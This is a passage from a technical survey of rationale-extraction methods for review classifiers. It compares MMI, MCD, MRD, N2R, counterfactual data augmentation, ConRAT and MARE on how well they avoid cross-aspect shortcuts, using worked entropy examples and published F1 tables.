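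However, MRD's predictor never learns to predict from the rationale. If users need predictions that depend only on the selected words, the developer has to train another predictor on the finished rationales. The results of the 2024 experiments don't include label accuracy for MRD, so they don't show how well such a predictor would work.

MRD's objective resembles the complement predictor of Yu, Chang and colleagues, which also penalises evidence left outside the rationale. They added the predictor to an MMI objective to get complete rationales, whereas MRD's extractor learns only from the remaining text.

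### The three criteria on taste and smell

Applied to the brand example, the three criteria give these values in nats:

| Selected text | MMI reward | MCD loss | MRD reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.37 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Taste | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

MMI, MCD and MRD all rank the smell sentence first. Only MRD gives taste and noise the same value, so an extractor that starts on either of them can improve only by moving to smell. Under MMI and MCD, it can also improve by moving from noise to taste.

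The MCD loss in each row equals 0.37 minus the MMI reward. This holds in general, because the average divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid Z))\big] = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X),$$

and the extractor can't change $H(Y \mid X)$. With perfect predictors, minimising MCD's loss therefore means minimising $H(Y \mid Z)$, which is what MMI does. MCD is a new way of training towards the old optimum. This fits the later admission by Liu and colleagues that MCD can't treat spurious text as noise.

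Any advantage of MCD over RNP must then come from training. MCD's predictor is trained on full reviews, so it learns to use the smell sentence even if the extractor rarely selects it, which should reduce interlocking. The extractor's training target is also more stable. If a positive smell sentence comes with a negative label, RNP rewards the extractor for selecting any negative text, such as a complaint about the taste. MCD rewards selecting the smell sentence, because the prediction from the full review is still positive. A2R's second predictor serves a similar purpose.

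For MRD, the average divergence is $H(Y \mid X_{-Z}) - H(Y \mid X)$. Maximising it means leaving as little information about the label as possible in the unselected text, which is a different goal from MMI's.

### Results on the correlated reviews

Both papers use recurrent encoders trained on the original, correlated BeerAdvocate reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative labels. The table gives rationale F1 in per cent. It has two columns for RNP because the 2023 paper's RNP scores come from the Inter-RAT paper, while the 2024 paper reports new, much higher scores.

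| Aspect | Sparsity | RNP, 2023 | RNP, 2024 | FR | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10% | 23.6 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| | 20% | 42.0 | 73.5 | 79.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| | 30% | 30.5 | 70.3 | 62.3 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Smell | 10% | 37.6 | 43.5 | 52.1 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| | 20% | 43.5 | 67.7 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| | 30% | 36.4 | 53.9 | 49.9 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| Palate | 10% | 24.0 | 52.4 | 42.3 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
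| | 20% | 27.8 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| | 30% | 22.6 | 34.0 | 34.6 | 42.9 | 43.0 |

MRD has the best F1 in every row and MCD the second best. The size of their lead over RNP depends on which RNP scores we use. MCD's lead averages 30.8 points with the 2023 scores and 7.0 points with the 2024 scores. The most likely reason for the difference is that Yue and colleagues didn't balance the labels, but neither paper tests this.

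The newer RNP scores also weaken the experimental case against penalties. Liu and colleagues take MRD's large lead over Inter-RAT as confirmation that penalties are limited, but their own RNP, which has no penalty against shortcuts, beats Inter-RAT in eight of the nine settings. The Inter-RAT scores come from the Inter-RAT paper, so the comparison mixes differences in method with differences in training data.

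The ninth setting is smell at 10% sparsity, where RNP's scores have a standard deviation of 21.7 points over five runs. Some of those runs must have failed almost completely. Across the table, the largest standard deviation is 1.9 points for MCD and 3.7 for MRD. For a developer who can train a model only once or twice, this reliability may matter more than the average gain.

MRD's average lead over MCD is 2.4 points, and nearly half of its total lead comes from palate at 10% sparsity. There, MRD's precision is 70.7%, compared with 60.9% for MCD, and its recall is also about ten points higher. Each method has a standard deviation of 1.9 points in that setting, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. At 30% sparsity, MRD leads by less than one point for every aspect. For appearance at 10% sparsity, neither method has much room to improve, since the length limit alone keeps F1 below about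 70% and MCD's precision is already 94.2%.

The choice of divergence can matter as much as the choice between MCD and MRD. Liu and colleagues also trained MCD with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. At 10% sparsity, this raised F1 from 63.9% to 65.9% for appearance, slightly above MRD, and from 53.1% to 58.0% for palate. F1 for smell fell from 65.8% to 62.2%. The largest change was a drop of 6.6 points for smell at 20% sparsity.

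The gains are harder to attribute to fewer cross-aspect shortcuts. Neither paper measures the off-aspect share, so some of the improvement could come from avoiding codes and failed runs. A comparison with FR, which targets degeneration, suggests that MCD may help specifically with correlated aspects, though the differences are small. On decorrelated appearance reviews, FR has an F1 of 82.8% and MCD 80.1%. On the correlated ones, at 20% sparsity, MCD leads by 82.3% to 79.6%.

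The published examples are consistent with this. In one review with a positive appearance label, RNP selected text about taste, and Inter-RAT selected text about smell and taste. MCD selected the description of the colour but also included "aroma is fruity", and MRD selected only text about appearance. The researchers chose these examples, which illustrate what the methods can select but not how often they do so.

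### When the label influences the text

Chang and colleagues' graph for the gueuze review, with its arrow from the smell label to the overall verdict, breaks the assumption that the label has no effect on the text. A positive verdict raises the probability of a positive label from 0.9 to about 0.988 when the smell sentence is also positive, so the smell sentence no longer makes the rest of the review irrelevant. Calculating the three criteria for the balanced environment of that example gives, in nats:

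| Selected text | MMI reward | MCD loss | MRD reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Overall verdict | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Palate | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Smell and verdict | 0.51 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Smell and palate | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

If the extractor may keep only one sentence, MCD, like MMI, doesn't distinguish between the three. MRD does better because it rules out the palate sentence, which adds nothing to the other two. But MRD no longer treats the verdict as noise, and scores it as highly as the smell sentence.

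If the extractor may keep two sentences, MCD selects smell and verdict, because only this pair brings its loss to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that half of their theorem still holds in such cases: any rationale that d-separates the rest of the text from the label contains all the label's direct causes, though it may also contain effects of the label. MRD scores all the pairs equally, since each leaves out one sentence that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time.

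Both methods are therefore likely to have trouble with the overall verdict when used to train a smell model. INVRAT might help if the developer can find environments in which reviewers arrive at the verdict differently. Neither MCD nor MRD uses information about environments.

The same problem arises if a reviewer writes little about the smell but describes the taste at length. Both criteria would then reward selecting some of the taste text, even though this would be wrong by the annotators' standard.

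### Strongly correlated aspects

MRD treats the taste sentence as noise only while the smell sentence is unselected. Once the extractor has selected the smell sentence, the taste sentence is the best remaining evidence, so selecting it too increases MRD's reward. In the brand example, the reward is 0.23 nats for smell alone and 0.37 for smell and taste together. MMI's reward increases by the same 0.14 nats when the selection changes from noise to taste. Once smell is selected, MCD's loss is zero with or without the taste sentence, so MCD does not reward adding it.

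This matters when the extractor is set to select more text than the target aspect occupies. Annotators marked 15.6% of the words for smell, so an extractor that selects 30% has to fill almost half of its rationale with other text. The choice of that text makes no difference to MCD's objective, while MRD's rewards taste text over neutral remarks. F1 doesn't measure this difference, because it counts a taste word and a full stop as equally wrong. Measuring the share of off-aspect text at 30% sparsity would show it. A developer who uses MRD can avoid the problem by setting the rationale length no greater than that of the target text.

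Stronger correlation makes the right choice harder to learn. Suppose the brand determines each text with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9. The taste and smell sentences then agree in 98% of reviews. Removing the smell sentence gives a reward of only 0.03 nats, because the taste sentence can almost replace it, and MCD's loss for selecting taste instead of smell is also only 0.03. Removing both sentences still gives 0.37. MRD's reward is now much larger for selecting both sentences than for selecting only the right one, and ordinary training noise could hide the difference between smell and taste.

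If the taste and smell sentences always agreed, the difference would disappear. Selecting the taste sentence would make the smell sentence irrelevant to the prediction, even though the arrow from smell text to smell label would still be open in the graph. The theorem is about arrows in the graph, but training can only measure statistical dependence. No method that only compares predictions can therefore tell two such sentences apart without reviews in which the aspects disagree.

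### Evidence stated twice

A reviewer may praise the aroma at the start and repeat the praise at the end. If the two sentences always have the same sentiment, either is enough for the best possible prediction. Selecting only one therefore satisfies MMI and MCD, but can lower recall if the annotators marked both sentences.

MRD has the opposite problem. Removing only one of the two sentences changes nothing, so each gets a reward of zero, the same as noise. Removing both gives a reward of 0.23 nats in the brand example. If the length limit allows both sentences, the reward favors selecting both, but if it allows only one, the reward doesn't favor either sentence over noise. An extractor that starts by selecting noise also gets no reward for finding one sentence unless it finds the other at the same time, which can happen by chance when masks are sampled randomly. Repetition is a bigger problem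 for CR because it scores one word at a time, whereas MRD removes the whole rationale at once.

Whether a good rationale should include the repetition depends on its purpose, and annotators disagree about it. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) reports that the original annotations of a set of film reviews cover 7.2% of the words on average, while later, more comprehensive ones cover 31.4%. An extractor that stops at the first sufficient phrase would do much better against the original annotations than against the later ones.

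### Measuring what the network uses

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, see MMI's handling of repeated evidence as a general weakness. Their example is a review with the words "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either half alone shows that the review is positive, so once the extractor has selected one, adding the other hardly improves the prediction.

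Part of the reason is mutual information itself, since a second piece of evidence often adds less information once the first is known, although the researchers note that this isn't always so. The other part is how a network turns its internal score into a probability. Suppose each positive phrase adds 2 to the score. As the score rises from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, the probability of a positive label rises from 50% to 88%, 98.2% and 99.8%. The first phrase lowers the loss by 0.57 nats, the second by 0.11 and the third by 0.02, so the extractor gets very little training signal to find the third.

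To check this on real reviews, they replaced a share of the words that annotators had marked for smell with random words from elsewhere in the same review, then gave the result to a trained RNP predictor. As the share of correct words increased, accuracy rose and the loss fell, quickly up to about 60% and more slowly after that.

Their method, N2R ("norm to rationale"), therefore gives the extractor a different goal. The predictor's encoder turns the rationale into a vector, and the extractor tries to make this vector as long as possible:

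$$\min_{\text{extractor}} \big[-\log \|\text{Enc}(Z)\|_2 + \Omega(m)\big].$$

The predictor still learns to predict the label from the rationale, and training alternates between the two networks. The idea comes from research on recognising inputs unlike the training data. A trained network responds strongly to inputs that match the patterns it has learned, while an unfamiliar input produces a vector close to zero. In a small example, a network with four inputs has learned to use only the first three. The input $(1,0,0,0)$ produces the output $(1,1,1)$, whose length is $\sqrt{3}$, and $(0,0,0,1)$ produces only zeros. In the word-replacement experiment, the vector's length kept rising until the input contained the complete human rationale, and rose faster towards the end.

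N2R needs no extra network and no environments. The tests used about 15% sparsity and five random seeds. The table compares its F1 scores, in per cent, with those of A2I, the attacker-based method.

| Target aspect | RNP | A2I | N2R | N2R with MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Smell | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |

Combining N2R and MMI works best, probably because they help at different stages. MMI gives a strong signal while most of the selected words are still wrong, and N2R gives a strong signal when most are right. For smell, N2R's lead over A2I is smaller than A2I's standard deviation of 2.5 points. The experiments don't include MCD or MRD.

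They also provide little evidence about cross-aspect shortcuts. The reviews were apparently already filtered, since the training sets have the same number of reviews per class as the decorrelated subsets in the 2023 paper (for example, 16,891 for appearance). The closest test of a shortcut has the model classify birds in photographs as water birds or land birds. In one picture, RNP selected a small part of the bird and a large part of the water, while N2R selected the whole bird. Across the test set, N2R raised F1 from 35.0% to 49.1%.

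N2R's objective gives no reason to expect the same on correlated reviews. The extractor's objective depends only on the strength of the predictor's response, not on the label or the aspect. If the predictor has been trained mostly on taste text, taste text will produce the longest vectors, and the extractor will keep selecting it. MCD also trains its predictor on full reviews, which include the smell sentence, but N2R, like RNP, trains its predictor only on the text the extractor selects. N2R therefore has no protection of its own against interlocking.

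## Changing the training data or modelling the aspects together

Taste text can mislead a smell extractor only if it predicts the smell label. Counterfactual data augmentation weakens this correlation by adding rewritten reviews to the training data. Joint models leave the reviews unchanged and extract text for several aspects in one network, so taste text can serve as evidence for an aspect other than smell. Both approaches keep the ordinary prediction loss.

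### Flipping the smell and keeping the taste

Plyler and colleagues illustrate the idea with the review "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific", which has a positive smell label. They replace the smell text with its opposite, leave the rest unchanged and flip the label. This produces a counterfactual, "This beer smells awful. It tastes terrific", with a negative smell label. They then train a new extractor on both the original reviews and the counterfactuals.

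The table shows the effect on 100 reviews. For simplicity, the smell label always matches the smell text, and the taste text agrees with the smell text in 82% of the original reviews, as in the brand example.

| Smell text and label | Taste text | Original reviews | Counterfactuals | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Positive | Negative | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Negative | Positive | 9 | 41 | 50 |
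| Negative | Negative | 41 | 9 | 50 |

The 41 reviews that praise both smell and taste yield 41 counterfactuals that criticise the smell and praise the taste. Before the counterfactuals are added, 41 of the 50 reviews with positive taste text have a positive smell label. Afterwards, 50 of 100 do, so the information that taste carries about the smell label falls from 0.32 bits to zero. The smell text still determines the smell label.

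Doing this perfectly would require knowing which text in every training review describes the smell, which is what the extractor is meant to find. Plyler and colleagues therefore rewrite whatever text an ordinary RNP model selects.

### Two generators, one for each label

The rewriting uses two masked language models, which predict missing words from the surrounding text. One generates text for positive labels and the other for negative labels. To flip a positive review, the method blanks out the rationale and uses the negative model to fill the gap.

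No examples of correct rewrites exist, so the generators learn from two indirect signals. A generator's loss is lower if the trained RNP model, whose weights stay fixed, predicts the intended label from the rewritten review. It is also lower if another network, the discriminator, fails to distinguish the rewritten review from real reviews with that label. After training, the generator writes the replacement from left to right, choosing the most probable word at each position.

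In one example, a reviewer described the smell as "a bit of grain, fairly mild". In the rewritten version, caramel malt and toffee dominate the smell, but the remark that there was not much to pick out remains, so the new description partly contradicts itself. Plyler and colleagues also found that the generated text was less varied than the text it replaced.

The generators are the most computationally demanding part of this method. Pretraining a language model on the beer reviews took a week on four graphics processors, and the method needed two kinds of pretrained model. With more than two labels, the obvious extension needs one generator per label and several rewrites of every text.

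### When the first extractor selects the taste

If the first extractor selects the taste sentence, the generator rewrites that sentence and leaves the smell sentence unchanged. The counterfactual becomes "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible", with a negative smell label. The same smell sentence now appears with both positive and negative smell labels, while the taste sentence still matches the label in each case.

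Plyler and colleagues assume that this happens at random in a share $\alpha$ of the reviews. With $S$ for the smell text, $T$ for the taste text and $Y$ for the smell label, the probabilities in the combined data are

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid S) = (1-\alpha)\,P(Y \mid S) + \alpha\,P(Y),$$

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid T) = \alpha\,P(Y \mid T) + (1-\alpha)\,P(Y).$$

They count the augmentation as successful if it removes more information about $Y$ from the taste text than from the smell text, so that the gap $I(Y;S) - I(Y;T)$ grows.

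In the brand example, this gap is 0.33 bits before augmentation. Augmentation widens it to 0.41 bits if the first extractor's error rate is 10%, leaves it unchanged at about 18%, and narrows it to 0.22 bits at 30%. If both texts were equally informative, the extractor could be wrong in up to half of the reviews before augmentation stopped helping. Augmentation therefore tolerates the most errors where the shortcut is strongest, which makes it suitable for correlated data.

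A real generator could do more damage than the error model that Plyler and colleagues describe as the worst case. The formula assumes that rewritten taste text predicts the label only as well as the original taste text did. Suppose the extractor always selects the taste text and the generator always rewrites it to match the new label. In the 100 reviews above, taste would then agree with the label in 82% of the originals and all of the counterfactuals, or 91% overall.

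### Results of a single round

The experiments used the correlated and decorrelated beer reviews, which Plyler and colleagues call RateBeer, and TripAdvisor reviews with location labels. All extractors selected 10% of the words. Two control methods help separate the effect of flipped labels from the effect of extra data. One rewrites the rationale but keeps the original label. The other flips the label and replaces the selected words with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The table shows average rationale precision in per cent, over six runs for beer and nine for hotels.

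| Data | Aspect | RNP | Same-label rewrites | Antonyms | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated beer | Appearance | 56.3 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| | Smell | 45.4 | 41.7 | 11.7 | 61.8 |
| | Palate | 35.0 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 41.2 |
| Decorrelated beer | Appearance | 86.9 | 82.0 | 67.7 | 82.8 |
| | Smell | 79.7 | 83.6 | 9.3 | 86.7 |
| | Palate | 46.4 | 66.0 | 10.8 | 67.8 |
| Hotel | Location | 26.1 | 31.4 | 12.3 | 39.8 |

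Counterfactuals give the best precision in six of the seven comparisons. Their lead over same-label rewrites averages 18.6 points on the correlated beer reviews and 1.9 on the decorrelated ones. This difference is good evidence that flipping the label weakens a link between aspects, since same-label rewrites leave that link in place. Label flipping explains little of the large gain over RNP for decorrelated palate, because same-label rewrites achieve nearly all of it. RNP's low average there also comes partly from failed runs.

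Counterfactual augmentation doesn't fully undo the effect of correlated ratings. For all three aspects, its precision on the correlated reviews stays below that of plain RNP on the decorrelated ones. A developer who has ratings for the other aspects can filter the data instead, but this discards most of the reviews. Counterfactual augmentation needs only the target label, as in the hotel experiment.

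Label accuracy changed little. On the correlated reviews, it rose by about two points for smell and fell by two to three points for palate and appearance. Replacing words with antonyms, however, lowered it to about 60%, probably because swapping single words destroys much of the smell evidence along with the shortcut.

The success condition doesn't explain these results well. RNP's precision for smell was 45.4%, so more than half of the selected words were wrong, far above the 18% allowed in the brand example. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a wrong word isn't necessarily about taste. But Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, also note that, according to the earlier analysis, the first extractors were too inaccurate for augmentation to help.

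They suggest that some errors do less harm than the earlier analysis assumed. If the extractor mistakenly selects the taste sentence but the replacement is about smell, the counterfactual reads "This beer smells great. It smells terrible". The review contradicts itself, but without the taste sentence it no longer connects taste with the label. If every inserted sentence were about smell, the break-even error rate in the brand example would double to about 36%. If inserted sentences are right only as often as selected ones, their formulas reduce to the earlier ones and the break-even rate stays at 18%.

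### Repeating the rewriting

If the second extractor is better than the first, it can also produce better counterfactuals. Plyler and Chi therefore repeat the process:

1. Train an extractor on the original reviews.
2. Let it select one sentence from each original review, and replace that sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label.
3. Train a new extractor on original reviews and counterfactuals together.
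4. Return to step 2 with the new extractor, again starting from the original reviews.

Training new generators in every round would take a lot of computation, so this version only moves existing sentences between reviews. This works because the extractor selects whole sentences, and one sentence about smell can usually replace another, whereas swapping scattered words would mostly produce gibberish.

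The replacements come only from reviews that the model classified correctly, and only from the 10% of rationales for each label where it was most confident. This filter is meant to raise the share of inserted sentences that are about the right aspect. It may fail if the model relies on sentences about taste, because strongly worded ones could then produce its most confident correct predictions.

Errors shrink from round to round only if they start below a certain threshold. In that case, fewer errors in one round leave a wider information gap between smell and taste in the next round's data, which makes the next extractor less likely to confuse them. If errors start above the threshold, the counterfactuals remove more information from the smell text than from the taste text, and each extractor is worse than the last.

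Plyler and Chi simulate a small case in which the right text predicts the label with probability 0.9, the wrong text predicts it with probability 0.85, and the extractor compares them on 35 observations. The first extractor selects the wrong text 27% of the time. The table continues this case with a rough calculation based on a normal approximation, and adds a second case that starts at 60%.

| Round | Errors when starting at 27% | Errors when starting at 60% |
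|---|---|---|
| First extractor | 27% | 60% |
| After one round | 3% | 67% |
| After two rounds | below 0.1% | 83% |
| After three rounds | below 0.1% | 98% |

The threshold in this case is about 55%. It depends on the amount of data and on how informative the two texts are, so it doesn't carry over to real reviews. A developer also can't measure the starting error without annotations for at least some reviews.

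The next table gives rationale precision in per cent, averaged over three runs. Each extractor selected one sentence. A language model wrote the headphone and restaurant reviews. The one-round column shows the same runs as the last column, stopped after the first set of counterfactuals.

| Reviews | Aspect | Complement predictor | RNP | One round | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | Appearance | 56.4 | 47.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 |
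| | Smell | 50.8 | 56.0 | 77.8 | 93.6 |
| | Palate | 30.9 | 23.1 | 24.7 | 37.6 |
| Hotel | Location | 60.3 | 71.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| | Service | 64.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| | Cleanliness | 50.5 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 |
| Headphones | Connectivity | 56.9 | 50.3 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| Restaurants | Food | 41.3 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 57.4 |

Repeated augmentation has the highest average precision for all eight aspects, but only some of the gains are reliable. It raises precision over RNP by almost 38 points for smell, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and by 17 points for location, with a standard deviation of 0.8. For cleanliness, the average barely changes, but the standard deviation rises from 2.7 points for RNP to 17.1. The standard deviation also rises for palate, which had the lowest starting precision, from 3.9 to 21.0. Errors that shrank in some runs and grew in others would produce this variation,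 but three runs are too few to establish that this happened. In the restaurant experiment, one of the three runs settled on an aspect other than food.

The process stopped within five rounds in every experiment. Each round trains several extractors, so the procedure takes many times as much computation as training a single RNP model.

### Counterfactuals written by large language models

The published results for this task don't show how well a large language model would write the counterfactuals. Plyler and Chi used a large language model to create two datasets, but they made the counterfactuals by swapping sentences, as they did for their other datasets. For extractors that select single words, they mention prompting a language model as an alternative to training generators, but they didn't test it.

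A language model would remove the need to train generators, and it might also avoid the problem of the first extractor. It could be given the whole review and told to reverse only what the reviewer wrote about the smell, instead of filling a gap that the extractor has chosen. The error rate would then depend on how well the language model separates the aspects. A developer could measure this rate by checking a few hundred rewrites by hand, and would also need to check that the text about taste had not changed.

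### Concepts learned from the overall rating

An extractor trained only on smell labels can select the palate sentence without penalty, because no other part of the model needs it. In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) instead train one model, ConRAT, to select several pieces of text, called concepts, at once. The model learns only from the overall rating, which depends on all the aspects, so text about taste or palate is legitimate evidence.

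ConRAT works in three steps:

1. A recurrent network selects $K$ blocks of text, one for each concept, all with the same preset length $\ell$.
2. A second network decides which concepts the review actually discusses and switches off the others.
3. A predictor computes a score from each remaining block, and a weighted sum of these scores gives the prediction.

Two penalties make the concepts compete for text. With one row of the matrix $M$ for each concept's mask, the overlap penalty is

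$$\|MM^\top - \ell I\|_F^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the expression sums the squares of all entries. The entries off the diagonal of $MM^\top$ count the words that two concepts share. Two blocks of ten words with four in common add $2 \times 4^2 = 32$ to the penalty, two identical blocks add 200, and two separate blocks add nothing. Separate blocks could still both praise the taste, so the other penalty measures how similar the concepts' vector representations are and pushes them apart.

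In a model with five concepts of ten words each, average F1 fell from 26.9% to 18.4% without the overlap penalty, to 17.0% without the similarity penalty, and to 21.4% when the model could not switch concepts off. Removing either penalty raised accuracy on the overall label by more than one point, so the decline in the rationales was again not visible from accuracy.

The developer has to fix the number of concepts before training. For the main results, Antognini and Faltings trained ten, kept the five that overlapped least on the validation reviews, and matched them by hand to the five beer aspects. With 20 concepts of 20 words each, average F1 fell from 44.9% to 32.8%. Their excerpts would cover 400 words, but the average review has 184, so they have to overlap.

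This setup doesn't let a developer specify a particular aspect. If none of the learned concepts matches palate, the model has no palate rationale, and someone has to inspect the concepts to discover that it's missing.

### ConRAT compared with INVRAT

The comparison used 60,000 beer reviews with equal numbers of positive and negative overall labels, not filtered to reduce correlations. RNP and INVRAT each used a separate model for every aspect, trained on that aspect's ratings. The table gives F1 in per cent for different block lengths.

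| Aspect | RNP, 10 words | INVRAT, 10 words | ConRAT, 10 words | RNP, 20 words | INVRAT, 20 words | ConRAT, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 18.5 | 36.3 | 34.8 | 26.5 | 49.6 | 55.3 |
| Smell | 24.0 | 20.8 | 22.7 | 21.5 | 26.9 | 33.6 |
| Palate | 20.6 | 12.1 | 17.3 | 20.4 | 24.1 | 32.3 |
| Taste | 15.1 | 17.9 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| Overall | 37.8 | 40.7 | 44.9 | 35.1 | 39.2 | 60.7 |
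| Average | 23.2 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 24.9 | 34.8 | 44.9 |

With 20 words, ConRAT beats INVRAT on every aspect, by 10 points on average. With 10 words, its average lead is 2.5 points, and with five words INVRAT is ahead, 18.1% to 17.5%. ConRAT's largest lead is for the overall verdict, the only aspect whose label it received.

ConRAT had no aspect ratings, which makes the result more impressive, but matching its concepts to aspects by hand gave it some information about the aspects after training. Part of its lead may also come from something other than competition between concepts. On electronics reviews, Antognini and Faltings ran ConRAT with a single concept, which ruled out competition, and it still reached an F1 of 41.3%, compared with 32.4% for INVRAT and 23.8% for RNP.

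Antognini and Faltings also had people guess the aspect from the rationale, as Chang and colleagues did, but their participants had to name the sentiment too, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. They used 100 balanced reviews for each combination of aspect, model and length. ConRAT had the highest success rate, followed by INVRAT. Smell and palate caused the most errors for every model. Antognini and Faltings suggest that people confuse these aspects with taste, so a wrong guess may not mean that the model selected the wrong text.

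Choosing the right text for an aspect didn't always lead to the right rating. ConRAT can predict each aspect's sentiment from the corresponding concept without training on aspect ratings. With ten-word rationales, its accuracy was 92.3% for appearance and 83.8% for palate. With 20 words, where its rationales were best, accuracy fell to 67.7% and 77.2%, while INVRAT reached 95.9% and 89.4%. ConRAT seems better suited to explaining an overall rating than to replacing a model trained to rate smell or palate.

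In *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems*, Antognini (2022) presents ConRAT as a generalisation of his earlier Multi-Target Masker, which learned rationales for several labels together. A developer who has ratings for every aspect can use a multi-target model and avoid matching concepts by hand.

### MARE

*MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses the aspect labels directly. Its BERT-based model puts one special token for each aspect in front of the review. Each token has its own learned mapping, which selects the words that belong to that aspect's rationale. In a hotel review that contains "good place and bad service", the location token should select "good place" and the service token "bad service".

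The model then restricts attention, the mechanism through which words in BERT exchange information, so that two words interact only if they share an aspect. If $m$ holds one mask per aspect, each entry of $m^\top m$ is the number of aspects two words share, and the model blocks attention between pairs whose entry is zero. The model predicts each aspect's rating from a special token that collects information from that aspect's words.

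Blocking the pairs completely is essential. An earlier form of deletion stopped deleted words from sending information but not from receiving it, so words from different aspects were not fully separated. Its F1 on the decorrelated beer reviews was 69.4% for appearance and 3.9% for palate, compared with 92.5% and 82.0% for MARE.

The aspects in MARE compete for words less strictly than ConRAT's concepts do, because a word may belong to several aspects and the loss does not penalize overlap. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with models that divide each word's probability among the aspects, so that a word selected for taste is no longer available for smell. MARE's aspects influence one another mainly through the shared encoder, which is trained on smell, palate and appearance labels.

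MARE trains on one aspect per batch, so the labels for each aspect can come from different reviews, such as location from one set of hotel reviews and service from another. Training this way used less memory and time than training on all the labels together, and it raised F1 for palate from 79.2% to 82.0%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that simultaneous training lets information leak between aspects before the model has learned to separate them.

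On the correlated beer reviews, the most useful comparison is with YOFO, their earlier extractor, which also deletes words inside BERT but handles one aspect at a time. The table gives F1 in per cent at three nominal sparsity levels.

| Aspect | YOFO, 10% | MARE, 10% | YOFO, 20% | MARE, 20% | YOFO, 30% | MARE, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 75.4 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
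| Smell | 77.5 | 78.9 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Palate | 67.4 | 77.0 | 56.0 | 61.5 | 46.9 | 49.2 |

MARE is better in eight of the nine settings, with an average lead of 3.0 points. Palate at 10% accounts for more than a third of the total lead. For appearance at 10%, MARE scores above about 70%, the most an extractor can score if it keeps exactly a tenth of the words. MARE can exceed this limit because it doesn't fix the length after training, and its precision and recall imply that it kept nearly 12% of the words.

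Both models score far above Inter-RAT, which averages 49.7% over the same settings. Joint modelling can't explain most of that difference, since YOFO also scores far higher without it. BERT alone doesn't fully explain it either, because the BERT versions of FR, A2I and CR scored much lower. Deleting words between BERT's layers probably matters most. Jiang and colleagues credit the correlations between aspects for MARE's results, but their ablations don't include a version of MARE trained on only one aspect, which would test this directly.

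On the hotel reviews, joint training helps less. MARE scores 5.3 points higher than YOFO for location, but 1.1 lower for service and 2.0 lower for cleanliness. MARE can also select nothing for an aspect that a review doesn't mention. For one review that discussed only the service, it left the location and cleanliness rationales empty.

These scores show which words MARE highlights, but its predictions may also depend on other words. MARE starts deleting words only at BERT's ninth layer. Before that, every word can exchange information with every other word, so the vector for a selected smell word may already contain information about the taste. MARE therefore lacks RNP's guarantee that unselected words don't affect the prediction, and its smell prediction could rely on taste even if its smell rationale were perfect. To test this, a developer could reverse the sentiment of the taste sentence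 in a review and see whether MARE's smell prediction changes while the selected words stay the same.

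## Choosing a method and judging a reported improvement

Published scores for the same extractor on the same aspect can differ by more than the gains researchers report for new methods. The table gives F1 scores (%) on beer appearance for extractors that keep roughly 10% of the words.

| Results published with | Training data | RNP | INVRAT | Inter-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVRAT, 2020 | 10,000 correlated reviews, one block of 10 words | 8.1 | 29.4 | – |
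| CR, 2023 | public subset of short reviews, BERT encoder | 20.0 | 26.7 | – |
| Inter-RAT, 2023 | correlated reviews, mostly positive | 23.6 | 36.2 | 54.6 |
| MRD, 2024 | correlated reviews, balanced labels | 60.0 | 36.2 | 54.6 |
| A2I, 2025 | decorrelated reviews | 48.8 | – | 41.6 |

RNP is 31 points behind Inter-RAT in the Inter-RAT row but 5 points ahead in the MRD row, where only RNP's score is new. Liu and colleagues copied the other two scores from published results, which seemed fairer because some earlier methods need very careful tuning. This avoids underrating the older methods through a careless re-run, but the methods in the row were trained under different conditions.

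### Why RNP's score rose from 23.6 to 60.0

The most likely reason is still that only the newer RNP had balanced labels. Liu and colleagues otherwise prepared the correlated reviews in the same way as the Inter-RAT paper in 2023, and they kept that procedure in 2024.

Without balancing, 94% of the appearance reviews are positive, so a predictor that always answers "positive" is right 94% of the time. The label carries 0.33 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when the labels are balanced. Finding the right words can therefore improve the prediction much less.

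If imbalance caused the gap, it should be widest for the most unbalanced aspect. It is:

| Aspect | Positive reviews per negative review | Average rise in RNP's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 15.7 | 35.9 |
| Palate | 6.4 | 19.7 |
| Smell | 5.6 | 15.9 |

The averages cover three sparsity levels. Three aspects are too few to prove the explanation, and the code and tuning may also have differed. Training the newer RNP on unbalanced reviews would settle the question.

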